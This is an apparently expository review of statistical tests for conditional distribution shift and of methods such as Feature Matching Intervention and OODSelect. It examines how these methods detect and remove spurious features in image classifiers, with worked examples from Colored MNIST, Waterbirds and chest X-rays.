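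Tests of conditional independence usually assume that each example's environment is random, whereas a developer often fixes the number of examples from each environment in advance. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2026) solves this by randomly choosing how many examples to keep from each environment and discarding the rest. With 2,000 examples in each of two environments, the paper's basic procedure keeps 3,785 of the 4,000. In one of the paper's simulations with no shift, a fast kernel test called RCIT wrongly detected a shift 50% of the time without this step and 4.8% of the time with it, against a target of 5%.

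### Why no test works for every continuous feature

*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that conditional independence is untestable in general when the conditioning variable is continuous. At any sample size, a test with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for every distribution that satisfies the null hypothesis has at most 5% power against every alternative, so it does no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

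The weak and strong images help explain why. With a continuous score, no two images have exactly the same value, so a test has to compare images with similar scores. But images with nearly equal scores could still be a mixture of two kinds whose scores differ only in the sixth decimal place, and the new environment could contain more of one kind. P(Y | Z) would be unchanged, yet a finite sample could look just like one from a real shift, so a test that avoids false alarms in all such cases can't detect real shifts.

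Shah and Peters note that their theorem covers the comparison of two conditional distributions, including distributions of discrete labels. But it assumes random group sizes, so Lee and colleagues proved a separate version for two samples of fixed size, with continuous responses instead of class labels. Their proof is by contradiction. If a two-sample test had more power than their version allows, someone could draw a very large random sample, keep the required number of examples from each group, and run the test on those. That would be a valid test of conditional independence with more power than Shah and Peters' theorem allows.

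The theorem does not apply when Z has only a few possible values, because one can run an ordinary test for each value and combine the results. Li and Xie use predicted classes, which makes the problem testable without further assumptions but also changes it slightly.

When Z is continuous, a test has to assume something about the distributions, for instance that P(Y | Z) changes smoothly with Z. Smoothness is plausible for a score, since few people would expect its sixth decimal place to matter. Every method below depends on some assumption of this kind, and its error rates are reliable only where the assumption holds.

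### Tests based on prediction errors

Shah and Peters propose the generalised covariance measure (GCM), which uses two regressions on the pooled data to predict the label and the environment separately from the feature. The test multiplies the two prediction errors for each example and averages the products. Under the null hypothesis, the average should be close to zero.

For example, suppose that half the images with a certain score come from training and half from the new environment, and that label 1 applies to 90% of the training images but only 70% of the new ones. The regressions predict 0.8 for the label and 0.5 for the environment. The new images have label 1 less often than predicted, and the average product of the residuals is −0.05.

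The test is valid if both regressions are accurate enough that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of examples. If both regressions make errors in the same region of the feature space, the leftover errors are correlated, and the test may report a shift that isn't there. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) identifies this regression error as the main source of excess false alarms in GCM and related kernel tests. Choosing the kernel to increase power can make the problem worse, and fitting the regressions on separate data does not by itself solve it.

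GCM can also miss a shift when positive and negative products of residuals cancel out. In one scenario from Lee and colleagues, where both a coefficient and the noise variance changed, GCM with random forests detected the shift 4.2% of the time with 2,000 examples. A later variant, the projected covariance measure, detected it every time.

### Density-ratio and conformal tests

Another approach is to reweight the examples so that the feature has the same distribution in both environments. Each example's weight is a density ratio, which is how common its feature value is in training divided by how common it is in the new environment. In the earlier example, weak images get a weight of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 and strong images get 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The weighted average for the new environment is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.95 = 0.88, the same as in training, so reweighting removes the false alarm.

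After reweighting, any ordinary two-sample test can compare the pairs of features and labels. Lee and colleagues use a classifier that predicts which environment each pair came from. Its weighted accuracy should be 50% under the null hypothesis. They also use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures the distance between two distributions with a kernel, a function that scores how similar two examples are.

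Hu and Lei's conformal test also uses density ratios. *De-biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing* (Chen and Lei, 2024) explains that the test scores every example based on its feature and label, pairs each training example with each new one, and computes the weighted share of pairs in which the training example has the lower score. Under the null hypothesis, this share should be one half for almost any scoring rule, so a poor rule reduces the test's power but doesn't cause false alarms. Poor weights can cause false alarms, and Chen and Lei's "de-biased" version adds a correction that makes the test less sensitive to errors in the weights.

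All these tests require the two environments to overlap, and they become unstable when a few examples get very large weights. Lee and colleagues show how much overlap matters in a simulation with ten features and a continuous response whose average shifts by 0.5. They restrict every feature to a narrow range in the version with good overlap, while the density ratio has no upper limit in the version with poor overlap. The results below are for 2,000 examples and a 5% target.

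| Test | False alarms, good overlap | Power, good overlap | False alarms, poor overlap | Power, poor overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio with classifier | 6.4% | 99.0% | 2.4% | 8.8% |
| Density ratio with MMD | 6.2% | 100% | 7.0% | 9.4% |
| Conformal | 6.2% | 99.6% | 3.0% | 68.8% |
| GCM | 6.0% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 70.2% |
| Conditional MMD | 8.2% | 100% | 5.6% | 49.0% |

This is a problem for validation environments, because an environment that changes the label relation may well also look very different from the training data. The ratio is also harder to estimate when there are many features. On a dataset of superconductors with 81 features, Lee and colleagues found that several density-ratio tests rejected too often when they estimated the ratio with a simple linear model. A more flexible estimator reduced these false rejections but took much longer to run.

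### Kernel tests and the problem of many dimensions

The conditional MMD in the last row of the table needs no density ratio. It compares the labels of examples with similar features, which works if similar features imply similar label probabilities. But with 2,000 examples, it took over 300 seconds on both of Lee and colleagues' real datasets, while RCIT took about 0.2 seconds or less.

Some kernel tests set their rejection threshold by resampling. *Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings* (2026) describes a procedure that pools the two samples, splits the pool at random many times, and checks how often a random split gives a difference as large as the one between the original samples. This version is for features with the same distribution in both environments. If the new environment had 80% weak images instead of 20%, random splits would even out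 the share of weak images and give the wrong threshold.

Comparing similar examples gets harder as the number of features grows, because the distances between examples become nearly equal. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Conditional Distribution Equality Using Generative Models*, analyse an MMD test that compares features and responses jointly. They prove that, as the number of features grows, the test ends up comparing only the overall distribution of the response. In one of their examples, the test had no useful power from 200 features upwards. The network that Li and Xie used on Colored MNIST produces 128 features, so a test on its full representation could have this problem.

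Jin and colleagues train generative models that produce artificial responses for any given feature value. However, their test needs two responses for the same feature value, such as a real one and a simulated one, which two separate sets of photographs don't provide.

### The flow-matching test

Tests can also use generative models when the samples are separate. *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models* (2026) compares the observed responses in one group with responses generated by a model of the other group. In *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions*, Zhu and Zhao (2026) use flow matching without generating responses. Flow matching trains a generative model to move random noise towards real data.

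Their test has four steps:

1. Draw a random noise value for each example, and pick a random point on the straight line from the noise to the actual response.
2. Train one network to predict the direction and length of that line from the point, its position along the line, and the features. Train another to predict, from the same inputs, which group the example came from. Both networks use the pooled data.
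3. On examples that neither network has seen, multiply the two prediction errors.
4. Use a kernel to check whether these products average to zero everywhere in the input space.

Under smoothness conditions, the two groups have the same conditional distribution exactly when the products average to zero at almost every input. The first steps resemble those of GCM, but GCM checks a single overall average, where positive and negative values can cancel. The accuracy requirement is similar to GCM's, in that both networks' errors must shrink towards zero and the product of the errors must shrink faster than 1/√n. The features also need to be continuous and to overlap between groups.

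Zhu and Zhao tested the method with 2,000 examples per group. Its false-alarm rate was between 5.2% and 6.4% in all six settings. With 100 features and a shift of 0.2 in the average response, it had 62.4% power, compared with 32.2% for the conformal test and 3.2% and 5.4% for two versions of the earlier generative test. At a shift of 0.5, its power was 100%.

It was not always the most powerful test. When the standard deviation of the noise doubled and the mean stayed the same, with 100 features and three responses, it had 56.6% power, while the earlier generative test had 100% with one type of model and 83.4% with another. In the same experiment with one response, the conformal test rejected 47.4% of the time when there was no shift and 48.0% when there was, so a rejection gave almost no evidence of a shift. Zhu and Zhao used a linear model to estimate the conformal test's density ratios.

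These simulations all use continuous responses, so the power figures don't carry over directly to class labels. Part of the problem is easier with a yes-or-no label, because P(Y = 1 | Z) determines the label's whole distribution given Z. The spread can't change unless the average does, so a developer can test for a shift by comparing two regressions. Testing is still difficult when the feature has many dimensions or the environments overlap little.

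## What did the first experiments show, and what follows a rejection?

Li and Xie first ran their test on Colored MNIST, with e = 0.1 as the training environment and e = 0.9 as the new one. They drew 200 images per predicted class from each environment, tracked the p-values over 5,000 training steps and repeated the experiment ten times. For the feature learned by ordinary training (ERM), the p-value in the new environment was close to zero. This is an easy case, because the new environment reverses the relation between colour and label. The p-values for a second network, trained on a matched subsample, stayed above 0.05 in both environments.

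### The tests that did not reject

In three other experiments, the ERM feature passed. Li and Xie don't report what the network learned in each, but we can calculate what it should have learned. When shape and colour indicate different labels, the best guess follows whichever is right more often. Shape is right 75% of the time, so the best classifier follows colour alone if colour is right more often than that, and shape alone otherwise.

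In the training environment, the best colour rule, "red means 1", is right 60% of the time. The best classifier follows shape instead, which is right 75% of the time in both environments, so it should pass the test. Passing is informative because a classifier that used only colour would drop from 60% to 40% accuracy and fail about 98% of the time.

The pass applies only to the predicted class, though. A network that estimates probabilities well would still use colour to set its confidence. For digits from 0 to 4, it would give label 1 a probability of 0.67 if the digit is green and 0.82 if it is red. At e = 0.4 the correct values are reversed. The predicted class is correct 75% of the time in both environments, so a test on predicted classes can't detect the reversal.

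The pass on the shift from 0.8 to 0.7 is harder to explain. "Red means 1" is now right 80% of the time in training, so the best classifier uses colour alone, and its accuracy should fall to 70% in the new environment. With 200 images from each environment, a two-sample test detects a shift of this size about 64% of the time, so ten misses in a row would be extremely unlikely.

One possible explanation is the way the plots summarize the ten runs. If the plotted line is an average, its calculated value for a two-sample test is about 0.10, which is above the 0.05 threshold even though most individual runs would reject. This explanation would fail if the test treated the training proportions as exact, because the average would then be about 0.02, below the threshold.

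The network may also have learned a mixture of colour and shape, since colour is only five points more accurate. If it followed colour in half of the conflicting cases and shape in the other half, its accuracy would fall from 77.5% to 72.5%, and the test would detect that drop only about 21% of the time. The network's accuracy at e = 0.7 would help show what it learned, since colour alone gives 70% there and shape alone gives 75%, but Li and Xie don't report it.

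They attribute the pass to the similarity of the two environments and conclude that the ERM feature is "good enough based on the data at hand". But they chose the sample size, and with 2,000 images per class from each environment, a classifier that used only colour would almost certainly fail the test.

Green examples have label 1 in 80% of cases in the 0.2 environment and 10% in the 0.9 environment. In an equal mixture of the two, the figure is 45%, so the best colour rule is right only 55% of the time. ERM trained on both environments together should therefore learn shape, and Li and Xie report that the feature it learns is good enough to need no remedy.

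### Feature Matching Intervention

If the test rejects the ERM feature, Li and Xie recommend replacing the model with one trained by Feature Matching Intervention (FMI). If the feature passes, they keep the ERM model. FMI needs no data from the new environment for training. It uses two networks and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a batch of training images and update the first network on it in the ordinary way.
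2. Sort the images by the first network's prediction. In each predicted class, keep equal numbers of images with each label and discard the rest.
3. Update the second network on the images that remain.

Only the second network makes the final predictions. If the first network has learned colour, matching makes colour useless, so the second network has to find something else.

The two-network design is older than FMI. *Learning from Failure* (2020), which Li and Xie don't cite, also trains a biased and a debiased network together, but it keeps all the images and gives more weight to those the biased network performs poorly on. Just Train Twice (JTT), one of the methods in Li and Xie's comparison, trains one model and then uses its errors to guide the training of a second.

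These methods assume that a network learns the easy spurious feature first, so its early mistakes identify the images where that feature misleads. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023) tries to keep the first network from learning those images later in training. It gives each training image an extra adjustable number that can fit a hard-to-learn label in the network's place, and removes these numbers before collecting the errors. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) instead trains its first model for a single pass through the data.

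Li and Xie found that FMI's accuracy also depends on when the second network starts training. With e = 0.9 as the test environment, accuracy was 57.9% when the two networks trained together. It was 17.1% when the first network trained alone for 4,000 steps before the second started, and 22.5% when it trained alone for 5,000. A well-trained first network should indicate the spurious feature more reliably, but the paper doesn't explain why the results were worse.

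### The theorem behind it

Theorem 1 states that FMI finds a classifier with the lowest possible worst-case error over all environments. It covers linear classifiers and has four assumptions:

1. The model learned in training relies on the spurious feature. The test is meant to check this.
2. Before noise flips it with probability q, the label depends on whether a weighted sum of the true feature's components is above zero. The input contains enough information to recover both features.
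3. The set of environments includes every intervention on the two features.
4. The possible values of each feature surround zero in every direction and are the same in all environments.

The proof starts with Lemma 1, according to which the lowest error any linear classifier can achieve in any environment is q. If so, the best classifier must agree with the true labelling rule everywhere. The proof then shows that in the matched subsample, where the spurious feature is independent of the label, a classifier can agree with the true rule everywhere only if it gives that feature no weight.

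Colored MNIST contradicts the lemma. Its q is 25%, but at e = 0.1 a classifier that uses only colour has an error rate of 10%. The proof assumes that labels are flipped equally often whether or not a classifier agrees with the true rule. Colour disagrees with shape on 30% of the images, and three quarters of those images have flipped labels, because colour is assigned using the label after flipping. If only a quarter of them had flipped labels, as in the dataset as a whole, colour's overall error rate would be 40%.

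Li and Xie adapted the proof from Ahuja and colleagues, whose stronger assumption about the noise rules this out.

Restoring the stronger assumption causes another problem, because the lemma would then also hold in the training environment. The best classifier there would already agree with the true rule on every training image. Matching on its predictions would make the label independent of the true rule, leaving the second network nothing useful to learn. If q were zero, the first network would make no errors, and there would be no matched subsample. The proof doesn't account for this because it treats the subsample as an ordinary environment, where noise still flips labels with probability q.

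FMI can still work, but for reasons outside the theorem. In Colored MNIST, it works if the first network learns colour alone, because shape is still 75% accurate in the matched subsample. It can also work if the first network falls short of the best classifier. This probably explains FMI's best result, on the synthetic cow problem from Aubin and colleagues. The numbers that describe the animal are a hundred times smaller than those for the background, so they are hard to use in gradient-based training. The first network presumably relied on the background and made some errors, which FMI could use. In Li and Xie's experiment, FMI had a test error of zero in all three environments, while ERM, IRM and two other methods averaged between 41% and 45%. The results were similar when a random rotation mixed the animal and background numbers.

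### Accuracy on Colored MNIST

For the main comparison, Li and Xie trained on two of the environments 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 and tested on the third. The results depend heavily on how one chooses the final model from the candidates. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, describe three methods:

- **Training-domain** selection uses held-out images from the training environments.
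- **Leave-one-domain-out** selection holds out each training environment in turn, picks the settings that do best on average, and retrains on all of them.
- **Test-domain** selection uses images from the test environment itself. They don't consider this a valid way to benchmark, because the test environment is supposed to be unseen.

Li and Xie give results for all three, with leave-one-domain-out as the main one. The figures below are test accuracies in percent.

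| Selection | Method | Test on 0.1 | Test on 0.2 | Test on 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-domain-out | ERM | 49.9 | 53.3 | 10.0 | 37.7 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | FMI | 27.0 | 47.5 | 57.9 | 44.1 |
| Training-domain | ERM | 71.6 | 72.9 | 10.3 | 51.6 |
| Training-domain | FMI | 22.3 | 51.3 | 28.0 | 33.8 |
| Test-domain | ERM | 63.4 | 67.9 | 24.1 | 51.8 |
| Test-domain | FMI | 22.4 | 50.8 | 60.9 | 44.7 |

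FMI's advantage is clear when the test environment is 0.9. There it led the best rival, JTT with leave-one-domain-out selection (44.5%), by about 13 points, although Li and Xie put the lead at more than 20. In the other two environments FMI did worse than ERM under every selection method, and its average was higher only with leave-one-domain-out selection.

Li and Xie acknowledge that their assumptions fail when colour is a weak signal in training. They suggest that FMI then loses too many samples and that more training steps would help. A calculation suggests otherwise:

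- **Test on 0.1.** The training environments are 0.2 and 0.9, where shape is the better guide, so the first network learns shape. Matching then removes shape. All that remains is the weak rule "red means 1", right 55% of the time in training and 10% at e = 0.1. FMI's accuracy was 22% to 27%, far below chance.
- **Test on 0.2.** The training environments are 0.1 and 0.9, where colour is uninformative on average. Once matching has removed shape, nothing is left to learn, so accuracy should be 50%. FMI's was 48% to 51%.

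More training on the same subsample would not restore the information about shape. The test should keep the ERM model in both cases. If it rejected that model by mistake, FMI would replace a network that had learned the true feature with one that had learned nothing or the reverse of what it needed.

The comparison with other methods also depends on tuning. Li and Xie used default settings for every method on Colored MNIST. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings per method. When they selected settings using the test domain, IRM averaged 70.2% on Colored MNIST, compared with 55.3% in Li and Xie's experiment and 44.7% for FMI. Across seven datasets, none of the eight alternatives they tried beat ERM's average by more than one point under any given selection method.

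### One training environment

FMI's main appeal is that it needs only one training environment. When Li and Xie trained it on e = 0.1 alone and tested it on e = 0.9, it reached 71.1% accuracy with test-domain selection, close to the 75% achievable from shape. ERM reached 12.1%, and the best competing method reached 42.0%. With training-domain selection, FMI's accuracy fell to 30.7%, compared with 10% for the other methods. The pattern was the same when they trained on e = 0.05 and tested on e = 0.95, where FMI reached 69.1% with test-domain selection and 21.4% with training-domain selection.

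The gap probably arises because colour is more accurate than shape on held-out images from e = 0.1, so training-domain selection favours models that use colour. FMI can produce a good model, but a developer with data from only one environment may not be able to identify it.

This also complicates the claim that FMI's feature passes the test. At e = 0.9, a model with 71% accuracy could easily pass, but one with 31% accuracy could not, because its predictions would be right far less often than in training. So the reported p-values can't be typical of the models that training-domain selection would choose.

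As further evidence that FMI learns shape, Li and Xie use Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. The FMI network's maps highlight distinctive strokes, such as the loops in 6 and 8, while the ERM network's maps highlight areas unrelated to the digit's shape. This is weak evidence, because the strokes are also coloured, so the maps can't show whether a network uses their shape or their colour.

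### Waterbirds

On Waterbirds, FMI reached 64.8% test accuracy, compared with 54.8% for ERM and 68.6% for CausIRL (CORAL), the most accurate method. Li and Xie write that FMI "consistently outperforms other methods", which their own results contradict. FMI's accuracy had a reported spread of 8 points over the five runs, so even its lead over ERM is uncertain.

They also ran the chi-square test on Waterbirds five times, for both predicted classes. They plot the p-values but don't state a conclusion.

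Li and Xie describe the split in two incompatible ways, so it is unclear what these results measure. In the main text, the test environment contains landbirds on water, so every image has the same label and a program that always answers "landbird" would score 100%. The chi-square test would also reject almost any classifier that sometimes mistook a landbird for a waterbird, whichever feature it used, because no image it called a waterbird would be labeled as one.

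Elsewhere in the paper, the training images all have water backgrounds and the test images all have land backgrounds, so the network can't learn during training to rely on the difference between the two. But the mix of birds also changes. In the original training set, about 85% of the images with water backgrounds show waterbirds, compared with under 2% of those with land backgrounds. Suppose a classifier ignores the background and recognizes each kind of bird 90% of the time. Of the images it labels as waterbirds, 98% would actually show waterbirds in training, but only 13% would in the test images. The test for spurious features would reject this classifier even though it doesn't use the background.

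### Several spurious features

Li and Xie doubt that FMI helps with covariate shift, where the frequency of inputs changes but the label's relation to the input stays the same. They leave datasets with several spurious features to future work.

The second limit matters because real data may well contain more than one spurious feature. Suppose that Colored MNIST images also had a small mark in the corner that matched the label 85% of the time, and that the first network learned only colour. Matching would balance the colours, but the mark would still predict the label 85% of the time in the subsample and shape only 75%, so the second network would probably learn the mark. That network would then pass a test in an environment where only the colours change.

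*MIMM-X* (2025) addresses this problem in chest X-rays. It divides the network's representation into separate parts for the diagnosis and for each spurious factor, so developers need to know what those factors are. One experiment used data in which a diagnosis of fluid around the lungs was artificially correlated with the patient's sex and age. On test data with these correlations reversed, every comparison method except rebalancing the data had an accuracy near 50%. A second experiment used an artificial correlation for sex and natural ones for age and a third factor. MIMM-X had the highest accuracy on the reversed data, at 70.2%.

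Newer methods still use a deliberately biased first model. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) trains one on artificially generated biased images and applies it to the real training set. The method treats the images this model gets wrong as those where the spurious feature misleads, and uses this grouping in a second training method. These methods are related to FMI but don't test it, and there seems to be no independent replication of Li and Xie's experiments.

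## Can a validation environment be found in existing data?

The easiest candidate to obtain is data already collected at another place or time. It helps only if the shortcut's relation to the label differs there, which is often hard to know in advance.

### Other hospitals and other years

In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), Sanmi Koyejo describes a 2019 study of a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition after diagnosing it, and the model had learned to use the tube as a cue. Such a model could miss undiagnosed patients, who need it most, because they don't have a tube yet.

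Suppose that 10% of the X-rays at the training hospital show a collapsed lung, and that a tube is visible in 80% of those and in 2% of the rest. Then 82% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 2% of those without a tube. A second hospital that also takes most of its X-rays after treatment would have about the same percentages, even if its scanners and patients were different. A model that relies only on tubes would do as well there as in training, so its feature would pass the test however many images the developer used.

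A hospital that takes its X-rays before treatment would be much more useful. If tubes appeared in only 5% of its images of collapsed lungs, the two percentages would be 22% and 10%. The training hospital's own records might also work if the hospital had changed when it takes its X-rays.

*Counterfactual Supervision-Based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) gives an extreme example of environments that differ without revealing a shortcut. A spurious feature is 1 or −1 in the first environment and 0.5 or −0.5 in the second, and its sign depends on the label in the same way in both. In the third environment, the relation between sign and label is reversed. A rule that uses only the sign therefore makes no errors in the first two environments and misclassifies every example in the third.

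Adding more environments of the same kind doesn't help much. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) started from a version of Colored MNIST with two environments where colour and label mostly agree and one where they mostly disagree. Adding another environment where they mostly agree left the worst accuracy across environments far below the median, while adding one where they mostly disagree shrank the gap considerably.

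Real environments also don't always change the features one would expect. Nastl and Hardt (2024) found that models restricted to features they judged causal generalized worse than models that used all the features. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of their datasets with the largest gaps, on income, public health coverage and voting. Many of the non-causal features had almost the same relation to the label in every environment, so these datasets contain no useful validation environment for them. Some of the largest changes were in features that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal, such as race and place of birth in the income data. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the classification was wrong or unmeasured variables were affecting the results.

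### Accuracy on the line

Researchers have built many public test sets from shifted data, such as wildlife photographs from new camera locations or tissue slides from new hospitals. Models usually do worse on these sets than on held-out training data, but the models that do best on the held-out data also tend to do best on the shifted sets. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) named this pattern in *Accuracy on the Line*, after finding it in satellite images, wildlife images, a synthetic task and variants of two standard photograph collections.

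The "line" appears when each model is a point on a plot of its accuracy in training against its accuracy under shift. Both accuracies first go through a probit transform, Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, which spreads out values near 0% and 100%. The pattern holds if, for some slope a and small ε, every model satisfies

|Φ⁻¹(training accuracy) − a · Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy)| ≤ ε.

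A positive slope a means that models that are more accurate in training are also more accurate under shift. If models got their training accuracy from harmful shortcuts, the slope should be negative. Many researchers have therefore taken accuracy on the line as a sign that spurious correlations are rare in practice.

Colored MNIST shows why this doesn't follow. Across models trained at e = 0.1, ranging from one that uses only shape to one that uses only colour, training accuracy rises from 75% to 90%. Over the same range, accuracy at e = 0.9 falls from 75% to 10%, so its slope against training accuracy is negative. But accuracy at e = 0.2 rises from 75% to 80%, so the slope is positive, even though e = 0.2 is also a validation environment for colour.

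### When does a shifted test set penalize a shortcut?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) that the pattern is an artifact of badly chosen test sets. They call a benchmark misspecified if its shift doesn't make spurious correlations harmful, because a model can then use every correlation in the training data and still do well. Their earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), states that for a benchmark to be reliable, the non-causal correlation must reverse or its signal must become weak enough relative to its noise.

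We can derive a version of this condition for a linear classifier whose score is the sum of a stable part and a spurious part. Suppose that both parts are normally distributed and independent given the label. For examples with label 1 in the new environment, the stable part has mean a and variance v, and the spurious part has mean m and variance u. For label 0, the means have the opposite signs. The classifier's accuracy is Φ((a + m)/√(v + u)), and the stable part alone would have an accuracy of Φ(a/√v). With a above zero, the spurious part lowers accuracy exactly when

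m < a(√(1 + u/v) − 1).

The right-hand side is never negative, so a reversed correlation (m below zero) always meets the condition. A correlation in the original direction meets it only if m is small enough for the amount of noise.

For example, suppose a and v are both 1, and m and u are both 3 in training. The full classifier is then 97.7% accurate, compared with 84.1% for the stable part alone. If the noise stays the same, the full classifier becomes less accurate than the stable part only when m falls below 1. At m = 1.5, the spurious signal is half as strong as in training, but the full classifier is still 89.4% accurate, which is better than a model that ignores the shortcut.

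This requirement is stricter than Li and Xie's definition. Their test could reject the shortcut at m = 1.5, because predictions that were right 97.7% of the time are now right 89.4%, but a benchmark that ranks models by accuracy would put the shortcut model first.

In Colored MNIST, colour becomes harmful once e exceeds 0.25, so the 0.9 environment meets the condition and the 0.2 environment doesn't. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line. According to Stanford HAI, the datasets came from two benchmark collections, WILDS and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's DomainBed. The audit's finding may help explain why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found ordinary training so hard to beat, since a method that removes shortcuts gains nothing on a test set where those shortcuts still work.

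Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for better test sets in natural interventions, such as a pandemic. A pandemic can abruptly change which patients a hospital sees and how it examines them. It can also change how doctors diagnose them, so a developer would have to check that the label mechanism stayed the same.

If models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracies don't fall on a line, that doesn't prove the models rely on a shortcut. *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to make the two accuracies negatively correlated.

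### Searching inside a test set

A test set that shows accuracy on the line may still contain many examples for which the shortcut fails. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, search for these with a method called OODSelect ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution). It has three steps:

1. Train a large and varied set of models on the training data, and measure their accuracy on held-out data from the same source.
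2. Record which examples in the shifted test set each model gets right.
3. Choose S of those examples so that the correlation, across models, between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the chosen examples is as low as possible.

There are far too many subsets to try them all, so OODSelect gives each example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimize

corr(held-out accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ(S − Σsⱼ)².

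The second term keeps the total weight close to S. The researchers trained up to 4,200 models per dataset. They used 60% of the models to choose the examples and 20% to choose the settings, then measured the final correlation on the remaining 20%, which had not been used to select the subset.

For each test set, the table gives the largest reported subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few unusual models affect it less. The last column is for a subset of the same size, made up of the examples that models most often got wrong.

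| Test set | Full size | Correlation, full set | Selected subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset | Correlation, most misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 (Camelyon) | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
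| Tissue slides, hospital 5 (Camelyon) | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Wildlife photographs (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
| Everyday photographs (VLCS) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

The chest X-rays gave the most striking result, a correlation of −0.99 on a subset of 10,000 images. The models learned from four collections of X-rays to tell whether an image shows any abnormality, and were tested on a fifth. For the subset of 55,000 images, the main text gives a correlation of −0.60, but the detailed results give −0.46. PACS is at the other extreme, with a weak effect in a small subset.

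Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues say their conclusions are the same with rank correlations. That holds for the chest X-rays, the comments and two of the photograph sets. But for PACS and hospital 5 the rank correlation is positive, so a few unusual models may have caused the negative correlations there.

The chosen examples have some things in common. In Terra Incognita, the bobcats in the subset are often partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while those left out tend to be centred and in daylight, as in training. Among the X-rays, the subset has nearly the same share of images with no abnormality as the full set (39% and 38%), but it differs in its mix of sexes, races and some conditions, and in its share of images with medical devices.

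The researchers also tried choosing the images least similar to the training images, as measured by a neural network. This usually gave positive correlations, so an unusual appearance is a poor guide to where a shortcut fails.

#### Are the chosen examples just hard?

Some examples are hard for every model, perhaps because they are blurred, and these would not help us detect shortcuts. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues therefore compared their subsets with the most misclassified examples. They report that correlations for the most misclassified examples are near zero and rarely negative, while random subsets generally keep the positive correlation of the full set.

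Difficulty may explain part of OODSelect's result, because the most misclassified examples also gave negative correlations, −0.44 for 7,500 X-rays and −0.51 for 500 slides from hospital 5. OODSelect reached −0.98 and −0.87 at the same sizes, so it clearly selects for more than difficulty. In the smallest subsets, the correlation for misclassified examples was often exactly 0.00, probably because every model got every example wrong, which left no variation to correlate.

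Wrong labels are a more serious problem. Greyscale MNIST digits have no colour to use as a shortcut, but if 25% of the labels are flipped, a model that recognises shapes better will agree with the flipped labels less often. OODSelect could therefore select the flipped digits and almost as many unflipped ones, nearly half of the test set, and still find a negative correlation. The comparison with misclassified examples wouldn't reveal the problem, because the most misclassified digits would be flipped ones that every model recognises correctly, and their correlation would be zero.

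By the same reasoning, wrong labels could explain the subset with 77% of the X-rays only if almost 40% of the labels were wrong, which seems implausible. They could more easily explain the smaller subsets. Different labelling standards could have a similar effect, and the four collections of training X-rays followed different annotation guidelines.

Like the matched subsample, an OODSelect subset depends on the labels, so a change in a feature's relation to the label there is not evidence that the feature is spurious. Developers can more safely use the subset to get ideas for new environments. For example, if most of its bobcat photographs are infrared, a developer can collect new infrared photographs, without regard to their labels or to any model's errors, and run the test on those.

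The subsets also depend on the training data. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested general vision-language models that they had not trained on these datasets, the correlations were positive, at 0.62 or higher. They warn against reading this as robustness, because the training and test images may be equally unfamiliar to these models, or equally familiar if the models were trained on both.

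### Searching inside the training data

With no second dataset at all, a developer can try to split the training data into environments. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel proposed a way to do this in 2021, called environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL):

1. Train a reference model in the ordinary way and then freeze it.
2. Divide the training examples between two environments so that the reference model violates IRM's condition as badly as possible.
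3. Train a new model on the two environments with IRM or another method that needs environment labels.

The second step maximizes the IRM penalty. If f is the reference model's output and Rₑ is its average loss in environment e, the penalty is the squared gradient of Rₑ(w · f) with respect to the scale factor w, at w = 1. A large gradient means the model is very overconfident or underconfident in that environment. EIIL keeps the model fixed and changes the environments to increase this penalty, whereas IRM changes the model to reduce it. In effect, EIIL searches for the two environments where the relation between the model's feature and the label differs most.

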